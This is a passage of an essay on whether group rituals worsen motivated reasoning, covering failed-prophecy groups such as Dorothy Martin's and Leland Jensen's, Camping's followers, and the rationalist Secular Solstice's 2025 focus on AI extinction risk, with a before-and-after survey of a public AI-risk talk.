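| After the social event | 70% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| After the ritual, if it only raises confidence | 85% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| After the ritual, if it makes people slower to change their minds in general | 70% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After the ritual, if it increases the bias | 70% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

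Only the last row would show that ritual makes motivated reasoning worse. An experimenter who measured only confidence would wrongly report a problem in the second row and miss the one in the fourth.

The study would have to be much larger than those of Aronson and Mills or Hobson and colleagues. Suppose the ritual widens the gap by 0.2, and the gap varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.8. The experimenter would need about 250 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, if the people were independent. But members of a group influence one another, so ten people from one group provide less information than ten strangers. With groups of ten and a modest correlation of 0.05 within each group, she would need about 37 groups in each condition, or 740 people in all.

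A single evening would also show only how one more ritual affects people who may have attended dozens. Newcomers might react more strongly, or might not yet care enough to react at all, so the experimenter should recruit both newcomers and regulars. She should question everyone again a month later to allow for forgetting. Gelfand's experiment suggests that people may keep awkward facts to themselves, so she should finish by giving one member of each group an unwelcome fact and recording whether the others ever hear it.

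## What groups did when their predictions failed

Outside the laboratory, several groups have predicted a catastrophe on a specific date, and the date has passed without one. Everyone in such a group gets the same strong evidence against the prediction on the same day. In a few cases, researchers had joined the group beforehand and could watch what happened.

The most famous case involved Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that beings from other planets guided her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University, and his wife Lillian. The university forced Charles out that December because he kept trying to convert people.

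The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. They described what happened in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), where they call Martin "Marian Keech". In their account, the saucers repeatedly failed to arrive when expected on the night before the predicted flood. Early the next morning, Martin received a message that God had called off the disaster because her group had spread so much light. Her followers had been turning most reporters away, but now they contacted the press themselves to share the news.

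The three psychologists had predicted something like this. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy cannot get it back by changing his mind, and he cannot deny that the flood didn't come. They expected him to relieve the dissonance by finding an explanation for the failure, then to look for other people who would accept it. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) lists the five conditions the theory requires. Members must believe the prediction deeply and must have done things for it that are hard to undo. The prediction must be specific enough to fail, and it must undeniably fail. Members must also have the support of fellow believers.

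### Had the group recruited before?

The University of Michigan unsealed Festinger's papers in early 2025, according to Bunk's *It’s One of the Most Influential Social Psychology Studies Ever*. They include the notes the researchers and observers made at the time. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compares these notes with the book and with 1950s UFO magazines, and concludes that the book's main claims are false.

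The theory predicts that the group recruited more after the flood failed to come, so how much it recruited beforehand matters. Festinger and his co-authors described two press releases, a few talks and little else. They wrote that Charles Laughead sent his first announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers in August, and that apparently none of them printed it. But Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, along with plans for a book of Martin's teachings. *Roundhouse* printed a second letter in October. Martin's messages from space had told her in April and May to spread the news, and she clashed with the local police over her attempts to convert high-school students.

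Kelly also shows that *When Prophecy Fails* classifies similar events differently. In early December, a cemetery plot salesman came to Martin's house, and she and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December, she spent an hour and a half doing the same with an air force sergeant. The book treats the first visit as part of a period of little recruiting and the second as an example of vigorous recruiting.

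Kelly's weaker evidence includes Riecken's note of "a great deal of proselytizing" on 18 December, three days before the flood was due. The saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so Riecken and his co-authors could count this as a response to failure. The letters and messages from earlier in the year predate that failure, and they show that the group was already looking for converts. They don't show that it was looking as hard as it did on 21 December, because nobody counted its attempts in either period.

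The group did change how it treated reporters. Kelly suggests that members had been too busy preparing for their journey to talk to newspapers that mocked them, and that afterwards they wanted to give their side of the story. The new enthusiasm was brief. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruitment.

### What the observers did inside the group

Martin's followers believed Riecken had great spiritual importance and called him Brother Henry. On 3 December he noted that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had brought it any kind of message.

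After the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed. He mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out of the house. Charles Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help, and Laughead gave a long speech about his own sacrifices. Riecken then went back inside and announced his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened at once and started writing. She wrote the message about the group's light saving the world.

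Kelly concludes that Riecken caused both the speech and the message. This may go too far, since Martin had already produced one explanation before Riecken walked out and might have produced another without him. But because Riecken took part in the night's events, we cannot treat them as a record of what believers do on their own.

Laughead told Riecken that he had given up just about everything, and added, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe." His sacrifices were not evidence that saucers would come, so if he meant this literally, he was describing motivated reasoning in himself. But he was trying to comfort a man who seemed to be losing his faith, and he may have exaggerated his own certainty to do it.

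The observers also gave the group false evidence. One of them, Liz Williams, told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a luminous man rescuing her from a flood. Martin took the arrival of Williams and a second observer, Frank Nall, as independent confirmation of her prophecy. Williams later pretended to receive messages from space. The researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. A follower who grew more confident as these strangers arrived may have weighed everything she saw fairly, rather than discounting the evidence against her belief, without knowing that the research team had invented some of what she saw.

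The group also had its own symbolic acts. Members meditated to music before a meeting, practised a password for boarding the saucers, and removed all metal from their clothes. The last two hardly qualify as ritual under Hobson and colleagues' definition, because believers saw them as practical preparations for a flight. Nobody compared members who took part in these acts with members who didn't. In the notes that Kelly quotes, the turning points of the night were conversations and Martin's writing, not ceremonies.

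### Who gave up the belief

Festinger and his co-authors wrote that the failed prediction did not shake Martin's or the Laugheads' faith. Kelly gives a different account. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know when a cataclysm would come. She later taught under the name Sister Thedra and attracted new followers, who compiled her teachings in 24 books. None of the books defends the 1954 prediction or the message that explained its failure.

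Kelly calls this recanting, and Martin certainly stopped defending the prophecy. But she seems to have denied ever expecting a saucer, rather than admitting she had been wrong. Charles Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps it was their spirits that were lifted, so the prophecy could have come true in another sense, without a saucer. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted or tried to spread the failed prophecy afterwards. In May 1955 they and their eldest daughter waited for another saucer, this one predicted by a different psychic.

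The rest of the group dispersed. Some had left before the final deadline. Others seem to have kept believing for a few days or weeks, but Kelly finds no good evidence that any of them did so for long.

Kelly also accuses the researchers of deliberately misleading their readers. In 1956 they reported that 33 people attended meetings in East Lansing, where the Laugheads lived, but that only eight were heavily committed and 18 could "hardly be called members". A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who believed completely. The notes show that the researchers knew of events that weakened their case and left them out. The notes don't directly show whether they had stopped believing their conclusion. People who had staked a new theory on one dramatic prediction might also count a salesman and a sergeant differently without realising it.

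### Does the wider theory survive?

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was rather narrow. He pointed out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their belief in UFOs after the prophecy failed, and he doubted that the study's flaws weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance much. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had already objected that scholars were judging Festinger's theory only by whether believers recruited after a prophecy failed.

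Whether a group's belief survived depends on which belief is meant. Kelly argues that only the prophecy and the explanation for its failure should count. Festinger and his co-authors compared Martin's group with the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in 1844, but didn't say the Millerites should have given up Christianity when he failed to appear. Similarly, the absence of a flood in Chicago is very little evidence about whether life exists on other planets.

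The failed flood prediction was strong evidence that nobody on another planet was sending Martin reliable messages, since the prediction came from those messages. Yet the Laugheads kept associating with Martin and accepting messages of the same kind. They seem to have given the failure nearly the weight it deserved as evidence against the flood, but much less than it deserved as evidence against psychic messages in general. This fits the idea that they were attached to the wider belief, though they had held something like it before they met Martin and may simply have started with a very strong prior.

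We therefore can't use Martin's group as evidence that failure makes people believe more strongly. Dissonance theory also rests on laboratory experiments, whose results are mixed. Kelly's discoveries don't affect those results.

### Two groups in fallout shelters

Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the first attempt to repeat the finding in 1962. They studied the Church of the True Word, a Pentecostal group that expected a nuclear attack. *When the Bombs Drop* (Balch et al., 1983) reports that 135 believers entered fallout shelters and 103 stayed there for 42 days, until their prophet told them to come out. They did not then try to win converts.

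Three-quarters of these people stayed underground for six weeks while the attack failed to come, so they evidently still took the prophecy or the prophet seriously, though families sharing a shelter would also have found it awkward to leave on their own. Their behaviour supports the prediction that committed believers can keep believing, but contradicts the prediction that they will recruit others. It doesn't show whether anyone became more convinced.

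Robert Balch and his colleagues followed another group for much longer, a small sect in Montana led by a chiropractor named Leland Jensen. The sect had split from the Baha'i faith, and Jensen announced that nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980. His followers built shelters and handed out thousands of leaflets. Balch and two students spent the night of the predicted war in three of the shelters. Over the following 16 years, the researchers attended meetings and conducted 47 formal interviews with members.

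The group met all five of Festinger's conditions in 1980, yet it stopped recruiting. At the first meeting after the failure, Jensen urged his followers to teach as never before and brought a large box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took any. Members were confused and demoralised, and attendance fell sharply. But nobody left the group for six months, and those who left later usually blamed quarrels or disputes over doctrine. Those who stayed said that God had been testing them.

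Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, made 19 more predictions by 1995. Balch and colleagues describe how ordinary members reacted as the failures accumulated.

| | 1980 | 1986 | 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Nuclear war | Halley's comet hits the earth | 18 smaller disasters, such as a bomb in New York |
| Preparation | Shelters, food stores, leaflets | Almost none | A few members stored supplies or camped outdoors |
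| Excuses made in advance | None reported | Some | Many |
| Recruiting afterwards | Stopped | No increase | Continued as before |
| Mood afterwards | Confused and demoralised | Business as usual | Little disappointment |

The two leaders, Jensen and Chase, behaved much more as Festinger would have expected than their followers did. After each failure they sent out new press releases and called for more recruiting. They said that the prophecy had come true spiritually, that some other event had fulfilled it, or that God had granted a reprieve. In October 1994, after many failed dates, Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record". The leaders had made the predictions publicly in their own names, so they had more to lose by admitting a mistake. But they may also have differed from their followers in temperament before they predicted anything.

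#### When an excuse is reasonable

Some of the members' excuses could have been sensible, even if they sound evasive. Members often said that Jensen was only human and might have the date wrong. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that he has real insight into God's plan, and thinks that a man with such insight would get a date right 80% of the time and a man without it 1% of the time. Each failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.99, or about 0.2, so her confidence should fall to 65% after one failure, 27% after two and 7% after three.

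If she thinks a man with real insight would get only one date in twenty right, the likelihood ratio for each failure is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. After twenty failures she should still be 80% sure of him. But she should never have given any of his dates more than about a 5% chance of being right, which is too low to justify spending her savings on a shelter. She must also give him less credit for a correct date, because its likelihood ratio is now 5 instead of 80.

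By the 1990s, ordinary members were acting roughly like this second woman. They still believed in Jensen's mission, but they made few preparations, and a former officer of the group thought that most would be shocked if a prediction came true. In 1980 they had built shelters as though the date were nearly certain. Someone who prepares like that and decides after the failure that Jensen was only guessing has changed the likelihood ratio to protect her belief. If she also treats his next prediction as a guess, she has learned something from the failure.

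#### What the group's gatherings did

Jensen's followers shared meals, met weekly and received religious teaching throughout these years. At a potluck dinner on the night before the 1980 date, he gave a fiery speech and members talked excitedly about the coming war. They held a similar dinner on the night before the comet was due in 1986, but he didn't address them and nobody mentioned the comet.

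In the 1990s the group added Sunday services, a choir and a governing council, but interest in the predictions kept falling. If these gatherings helped sustain belief in the dates, they didn't do enough to stop the decline. They may have helped keep the group together by giving members something to share that didn't depend on a date. Former council members thought the group had created new offices and activities partly to keep people motivated as the predictions lost influence. But a council meeting is hardly a ritual, and nobody compared members who attended often with those who rarely came.

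### Groups that leave no record

Scholars of new religions have mostly held that groups survive failed prophecies. J. Gordon Melton wrote in 1985 that such failures tend to strengthen religious groups. Dawson (1999) reviewed the published cases and agreed that many groups survive, but warned against relying on Martin's group, many of whose members were researchers. In a passage quoted in Aphelis' *If six o’clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes*, he adds that groups survive for much more complicated reasons than Festinger and his co-authors implied.

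Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that groups usually end after their predictions fail. Melton and Dawson had both counted Martin's group as a survivor. Of the five groups Melton cited as evidence of survival, two broke up immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can establish what happened to another. Dawson listed a Canadian group as a survivor although, according to his own source, it no longer existed.

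The published cases also probably overrepresent groups that survived. A group that lasts for decades publishes books, keeps archives and has members scholars can interview, whereas one that dissolves within a month may leave only a newspaper clipping. If 100 groups made predictions that failed and 30 of the groups survived, scholars who later found 80% of the survivors but only 10% of the others would study 24 groups that survived and 7 that didn't. They would conclude that 77% of groups survive, when the true figure is 30%.

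A researcher can avoid much of this bias by choosing groups before the predicted date, as the psychologists did with Martin's group and Balch did with Jensen's. This method still favours groups large or loud enough to attract attention. Surviving groups are easier to find, so if most groups in the published record dissolved, the true rate of dissolution is probably even higher.

Many small groups would have dissolved even without a failed prophecy, so a high rate of dissolution doesn't prove that failed prophecies destroy groups. Kelly cites the historian Greg Eghigian, who found that local flying-saucer clubs of the period often lasted only a few months because of quarrels over personalities, doctrine and rank. Martin's group also faced the police, and a court had questioned Charles Laughead's sanity. To measure the effect of failure, a scholar would need to compare groups whose prophecies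 failed with similar groups that never set a date.

Kelly also argues that groups do better after a failed prediction if they based it on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if they relied on a leader's psychic powers. This may be because people who trusted the Bible can decide they misread it, while people who trusted a psychic have to explain why the psychic was wrong. Chase used the first defence when he said his group could not be false prophets because they only interpreted scripture.

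#### Members who leave

The same bias can occur inside a single group. Suppose that, of the 33 people who attended the East Lansing meetings, the eight committed members were each 90% sure of the prophecy, the seven doubters 50% sure, and the other 18 people 20% sure. Their average confidence would be 43%. If the 18 then left and everyone who stayed became 10 percentage points less confident, the average among those remaining would be 61%.

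An observer who met the group before and after would think that the failure had strengthened its belief, although nobody in it had become more confident. To avoid this mistake, she would need to question the same people both times, including those who had left. The people who stay can make the same mistake when they see that everyone still in the group is a committed believer.

### How long a group lasts and how firmly it believes

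A group can survive after its members lose confidence in what first brought them together, as Jensen's did. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler's *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003) helps explain how. They collected records of 83 religious and secular communes in the nineteenth-century United States and counted the sacrifices and restrictions each imposed, such as giving up certain foods or possessions and limiting contact with outsiders. Communes that demanded more of their members tended to last longer if they were religious, but not if they were secular.

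This fits the theory that demanding requirements keep out people who would take the benefits of a commune without doing their share of the work. Effort justification might contribute too, but if suffering for a group were enough to keep people committed to it, strict secular communes should also have lasted longer. It is uncertain whether having more rules made communes last longer, because a commune that survives for fifty years has more time to invent rules than one that fails after two.

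Sosis and Bressler measured how many years a commune lasted, not what its members believed. Members might have stayed because they were more convinced, or because they trusted one another, had nowhere else to live or had given away their property. Some of the communes' requirements were rituals, but others were ordinary prohibitions, so the overall result doesn't isolate the effect of ritual. If a community has held the same ceremony for decades, an outsider can conclude that it is able to keep its members, but can conclude very little about how fairly they weigh evidence.

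### Offering believers money before the date

People's choices about money can reveal more about their beliefs than whether their group survives. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) studied followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping who expected the world to end on 21 May 2011. Camping taught that God would take true believers up to heaven that day, an event known as the Rapture. Shortly before the date, the researchers offered these followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, to be paid after it.

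Nearly all of Camping's followers in the experiment preferred the $5. The researchers made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but had not accepted this date. The Adventists were generally willing to wait for much smaller sums, so Camping's followers probably didn't take the $5 just because they were impatient or didn't trust strangers to pay later.

Suppose a person cares only about the money and thinks it will be useless after the world ends. If she gives the prophecy a 50% chance, she should value the later $500 at $250. If she gives it a 90% chance, she should value it at $50. She should prefer $5 now only if she is at least 99% sure. Someone who privately doubted Camping and repeated his message to please her friends therefore had a good reason to wait for the $500.

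The choices are strong evidence of sincerity, but the figure of 99% is less certain. Like Rigoli, Augenblick and colleagues build on Pascal's wager, and they model religious faith as a "demand for beliefs" that people can value for their own sake. A follower who thinks God rewards unwavering faith might feel that planning for 22 May would be a betrayal. If she were only 80% sure, a later $500 would be worth $100 to her on average, but she could still refuse it, and her choice would look the same as that of someone who was 99% sure.

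The experiment also took place before the evidence against the prophecy arrived. It shows that sincere people can be extremely confident in a false prediction, but not how they became so confident or what they believed on 22 May. Some may have abandoned the belief overnight, while others may have accepted Camping's new explanation that a spiritual judgement had taken place and the world would end on 21 October.

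That second date would have allowed a better test, because an experimenter could have repeated the offers in early October to the same people, including those who had left. If a woman had refused $500 in May but in October chose to wait for $20 instead of taking $5, her confidence would have fallen from about 99% to 75% or less, again assuming that she cared only about the money. The experimenter could also have asked some followers, chosen at random, to pray together before they decided, to test whether the ritual affected their choices.

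## Checking a ritual about human extinction: the Secular Solstice

Harold Camping's followers learned on 22 May 2011 that the world had not ended. People who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity have no such date. If they are wrong, they will probably find out slowly, from mixed evidence, which is when moderately discounting contrary evidence does the most harm. Some of them meet every winter for a ritual called the Secular Solstice, and in 2025 its founder made extinction by AI the theme of the gathering in Berkeley, California.

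The ritual belongs to the rationalist community, which formed in the mid-2000s around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, and whose members try to reason more accurately. Raymond Arnold, a web developer who was raised Catholic and became a humanist, founded the ritual. According to Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday*, he held the first Solstice in December 2011 with 19 friends in a New York apartment. They sang about the first winter campfires and about new technology, and put out their lamps until one candle remained. According to the event's website, Secular Solstice, they then put out the candle, sat in the dark together, and relit the lights. Later Solstices have mostly kept this movement from light to darkness and back.

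Arnold wanted the ceremony to change how people felt about things they already believed. He wrote at the time that he could work out which problems mattered most but could not feel their importance. Preparing the first Solstice, he wrote, had finally helped him give existential risk the weight it deserved. A ceremony can do this without distorting anyone's judgement, just as reading out the names of people who died in a flood can.

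### The safeguards

When Arnold described the first Solstice on LessWrong, one reader replied with a set of safeguards based on things that had gone wrong in other communities. Nobody should feel pressured to say or sing anything they suspect is untrue. Anyone may stay silent or depart from the script for that reason without explaining why, and organisers should change a script that people often depart from. A ceremony may mark what people believe now, but it must not stop them from giving up the belief when the evidence changes. Symbolic acts should have only small practical consequences, a rule that would also limit attachment by discouraging large sacrifices.

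Another reader worried that organisers would treat any such list as complete and do something equally bad that was not on it. This reader suggested a moderator who would inspect each ritual but never tell the organisers what to avoid.

The right to stay silent is harder to use than it sounds. In *Boston Secular Solstice 2024* (2024), the organisers told newcomers to expect "social pressure to join in the singing". The warning helps people decide whether to come, but those who come and want to stay silent still have to resist the pressure. Silence lets a doubter avoid singing words she doesn't believe, but the people around her don't learn from it that she has doubts.

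In 2018 Arnold published a statement of principles that he had included in the Solstice songbook since 2012. He asked people to consider beforehand, in a calm moment, whether the ceremony's ideas seemed true and good enough to reinforce with "emotional tricks", and he asked organisers to review the content every year. He wrote that the more specific a factual claim was, the vaguer the songs and stories about it should be, because organisers had to be ready to discard any such claim, however pretty the lyric. On AI, he claimed only that it was possible and would probably transform the future sooner or later, for better or worse.

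Some members wanted stronger protection. In the discussion thread *Bay Solstice 2017* (2017), one worried that the speeches gave a false appearance of consensus. This member proposed that organisers explain in advance which emotional effects they were aiming for, give the audience five minutes to consider whether to go ahead, make a place where objectors could stand and be counted, and plant a few dissenters in the crowd. The last idea came from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people often repeated an obviously wrong answer that everyone before them had given, but did so much less often when one other person gave the right answer.

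Someone, apparently Arnold, replied agreeing with the aim but calling it very hard to achieve with a large audience. People find a song sacred partly because they have known it for years, so an organiser can't replace everything each winter. If anyone could interrupt, arguments might take over the evening, and a programme that offended nobody would probably be too bland to move anyone. The writer favoured telling people at the start that the songs were meant to influence their emotions, perhaps letting them show disagreement silently, and setting aside a space to argue afterwards.

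### The 2023 event: presupposing the risk

Jeffrey Heninger worked at an AI safety office and lived in a rationalist group house, but he was also a Christian who went to church every week. He attended the Berkeley Solstice in December 2023 and took notes throughout. In *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* (Heninger, 2024), he objected that the speakers had raised concern about AI by treating the danger as common knowledge rather than arguing for it. He wrote that people often take their beliefs from what seems normal around them, and that the organisers of the community's biggest event have unusual power over what seems normal.

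Heninger guessed that the median person in the room put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 25%, compared with about 5% among AI researchers and 0.5% among forecasters. He thought the organisers and speakers were much more pessimistic than the audience. If so, a newcomer who judged the community by what she heard from the stage would have overestimated how worried its members were.

He also found it jarring that the same programme included songs about a glorious future built by powerful AI. Someone attached to both the fear of extinction and the hope for that future would have a motive to discount evidence that AI will change much less than either implies.

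Anna Tchetchetkine, that event's creative lead, answered that it was a series of reflections by different people, not a creed. She fully agreed only with the speeches she had written herself. One lyric expressed hope for errors in "proofs we'll all die", but she did not believe any such proof existed. Heninger replied that including an idea in the programme still signalled to people that it was acceptable for high-status members to believe it.

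Someone who had organised several smaller Solstices in Boston conceded more, agreeing that the ceremony presupposes a worldview instead of arguing for it, and considered that essential to the event. A central reading in many Solstices teaches that nothing guarantees humanity's survival, which is a much weaker claim than that humanity will probably not survive. Heninger's complaint is strongest where a programme slides from the weaker claim to the stronger one.

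He used the right to silence that evening, partly because he dislikes singing words he disagrees with. He wrote that checking each line in advance was possible but took effort. As an outsider who felt he didn't belong, he had less to lose by keeping quiet than a member whose friends were all singing.

#### Is a ritual worse than ordinary conversation?

Arnold's main defence is that ritual endangers judgement less than ordinary exposure to peers' beliefs, a risk nearly everyone accepts without thinking. He argued after the first Solstice that anyone who worries about singing a few songs once a year should worry more about a community that discusses the same idea all year.

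He may well be right about which influence is larger. Suppose that conversation raises the odds a member gives to catastrophe by 2% every week for no good reason, and that one stirring ceremony multiplies them by 1.5. After 52 weeks, conversation alone would have multiplied her odds by 2.8. If she started at a probability of 20%, that would take her to 41%, and adding the ceremony would take her to 51%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that ritual can be the smaller influence and still add a good deal to the error.

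Conversation also gives her friends a chance to answer back. Nobody can ask for evidence in the middle of a song.

Songs are also difficult to correct later. Tchetchetkine once changed one word of "What a Wonderful World", so that babies "may" rather than "will" learn more than the singer will ever know, and received a lot of comments about it. But organisers do correct some errors. Heninger notes that one song no longer falsely claims the Church tortured Galileo. A historical mistake is easier to fix than a prediction, because people can look up what happened to Galileo and few people at a Solstice would feel they had lost anything from the correction.

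### The 2025 event: "the last Solstice"

On 6 December 2025, nearly 500 people filled a theatre in Berkeley. Religion News Service reported that the guest list included researchers from the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic and from non-profits working on AI safety. The ceremony could therefore affect the judgement of people whose work bears on the risk of extinction. A band and a 28-person choir performed between speeches, and the lights dimmed a little with each bleaker item. Arnold sat at the edge of the stage and whispered, his voice breaking, that he didn't think "we're gonna make it" and that this might be the last Solstice. A song called "The Last Lifeboat" followed.

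Then the lights slowly came back up during more defiant songs. Robert Miles, an AI safety researcher who makes popular videos, adapted C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about nuclear war and urged people to let the AI find them working, singing and playing with children. At the end, hundreds of people sang about their descendants waving goodbye to a dying sun.

Arnold had let others run the event for years, but he came back to lead this one. A few days beforehand, he explained in *Future Proofing Solstice* (Arnold, 2025) that his own estimate of the chance of catastrophe had passed 50%, and that he doubted the Solstice could help people face extinction in a healthy way. He saw two honest choices, which were to announce that the Solstice would not look closely at whether humanity would survive, or to find a way to examine the question that would be good for people even if the answer was no.

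His speech was far more specific about AI than the 2018 statement. He presented it as his own belief, and wrote afterwards in *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (Arnold, 2025) that he had not wanted anyone else to adopt it. He expected fewer than a quarter of the audience to share his pessimism. He wanted people to grieve in advance so that a vague fear would affect them less, and he hoped those who were unsure would then be able to think more clearly.

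That hope is plausible, because if people avoid seeing a danger they dread, as in the experiments of Engelmann and colleagues, a ceremony that made the dread bearable could improve their judgement. But vividly imagining extinction for an evening might also make it seem more likely than the evidence warrants. We can't tell which happened from Arnold's intentions, because people can absorb a belief from a speaker who doesn't mean to spread it.

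#### Rehearsing with doubters

Arnold made more effort with people who disagreed with him than the earlier safeguards required. He held three rehearsals, tried each time to invite people the theme would put off, and changed the wording in response. Half an hour before the event began, he was still revising a speech with someone who had felt alienated at the dress rehearsal.

These rehearsals checked whether doubters felt welcome, not whether the claims were sound. Removing every phrase that makes sceptics bristle could even make a speech more persuasive to them, because those phrases would have prompted them to start objecting. To guard against that, an organiser could ask the same people for the best evidence against the speech's claims and include it in the speech.

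Near the end, several people described how they lived with the possibility of doom. Arnold wanted one of the speakers to be someone who did not work on existential risk, but he never found one. A few people considered it and withdrew because the mood felt wrong to them. This kind of selection can badly distort what an audience hears. Suppose a quarter of a community is very pessimistic, and that 80% of the pessimists but only 10% of the others would agree to speak at such an event. Pessimists would make up 73% of the willing speakers, even if the organiser invited everyone.

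#### What people said afterwards

Arnold soon received warm praise, including from people much more optimistic than he was. He added that he didn't expect to have heard from the critics yet, and that some people had reportedly left halfway through, before the hopeful part. He later told Religion News Service, without giving counts, that judging by the feedback, a small minority had felt "alienated" or "annoyed", while many others had found the event moving or even "healing". People who left early were probably less likely to fill in the feedback form, although Arnold specifically asked them to.

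One person who had left the 2024 Solstice feeling defiant wrote that this one left them angry and sad, and that the uplifting section seemed weakly argued compared with what came before it. Another attendee, Amanda Luce, had worried that the theme would exclude newcomers, but afterwards felt that the service "was for the AI Doomers" and that it was sometimes important to hold the rituals "we need for ourselves". Her comment gives some reason for concern about attachment to the belief in doom. If a ceremony makes people feel they belong because they expect doom, then evidence against doom also threatens their place in the group.

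Someone who stayed away told Arnold that rationalist culture seemed fixated on pessimism, and that people could win status by being sad publicly. Arnold thought the community's pessimism was about right as a prediction, but he gave an example that supported the worry. He thought rationalists had been right to take COVID-19 seriously early on, yet a year later many seemed stuck in precautions that were probably too strict. This is one insider's impression, and it can be explained without ritual, but it is the kind of failure at issue, in which a group responds well to alarming evidence but slowly to reassuring evidence.

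Arnold has said that making every Solstice about extinction would be a bad mistake. Focusing on extinction only once limits one danger, that people will count the same speech as new evidence each winter.

The tradition has continued since. Boston held its tenth Solstice later that December, and its music leader asked for feedback through a survey in *Boston Solstice 2025 Retrospective* (2025). *Bay Summer Solstice 2026* (2026) advertised a day by the sea on 20 June 2026 to celebrate warmth, light and community, ending with a march to watch the sunset. Neither fact shows whether the 2025 event changed what anyone believes about AI.

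### What an observer would check

An observer can learn a good deal about a ritual from its programme and organisers, but not how it affects the way people weigh evidence. The organisers streamed the 2025 event, as announced in *Livestream for Bay Secular Solstice*, so outsiders could at least check what the speakers said.

| What to check | What is known about the Berkeley Solstice |
|---|---|
| Does the ceremony state a claim that evidence could overturn? | Yes, in 2025, as Arnold's personal belief |
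| Do those present hear the case against it? | Heninger heard no argument for the claim in 2023. In 2025 the speakers differed in outlook, but one kind of dissenter was missing |
| Can people opt out at little cost? | They can stay silent or step outside. The social cost is unknown |
| Do they know what the others believe? | Heninger and Arnold have published only guesses |
| Do organisers change the words when the facts change? | They have corrected history in songs. No such case is known for a claim about AI |
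| Do organisers hear from people who left? | They asked for comments. The number who replied is unknown |
| Do people's estimates change overnight? | Unknown |
| Do people weigh good and bad news less evenly afterwards? | Unknown |

The last row matters most, and the first six can't substitute for it, because safeguards such as including dissenters don't determine whether a ceremony's audience is fair-minded the next morning. On the known facts, an observer has reason to suspect that the Solstice makes the community look more pessimistic than it is, but no good evidence that it makes anyone discount reassuring news.

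The fourth row would be the easiest to fill. Organisers could ask everyone for an anonymous estimate at the door and show all the estimates on the screen before the first speech. Newcomers would then know how many people in the room disagreed with the speaker.

### Measuring a change of mind

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, show how organisers could fill the row on overnight changes. The event was a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The same before-and-after method would work for a ritual.

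People answered an anonymous survey on their phones before and after the Solstice. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares were able to match the before and after answers of 89.

Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because it is the estimate of the person in the middle of the group, and a move from the 40–60% range to the next one up changes it by 20 points.

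Newcomers moved most.

| How much people had heard about the topic | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing at all. Since the experts' result depends on two people, it says little about experts in general.

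#### What the survey cannot show

Newcomers may have moved because the arguments were new to them and good. They may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just applauded, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, or thought harder about a question they had first answered in a few seconds. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the shift, which compares the observed split of 29 up and 6 down with an even chance of moving either way. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the ratio can't show whether good arguments or social pressure caused the shift, because either would be expected to move most people up.

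People also became more confident, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but someone swayed by a persuasive speaker would also feel more confident.

The organisers could have measured the effect of being in the room by randomly assigning half the applicants to a control group that read the same arguments at home. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered it was about 4.4 points, not 6.4. The second survey came straight after the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted a week.

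Even a perfect control group would not show whether the Harvard audience reasoned badly, because people who hear new arguments should sometimes change their minds. The Solstice would be a better test, because regulars who know the songs and have read the arguments many times should learn almost nothing new about AI during the evening. They therefore have no reason to expect to be more worried the next morning. If their estimates of the risk rose by several points after one Solstice and again after the next, the most likely causes would be mood and company.

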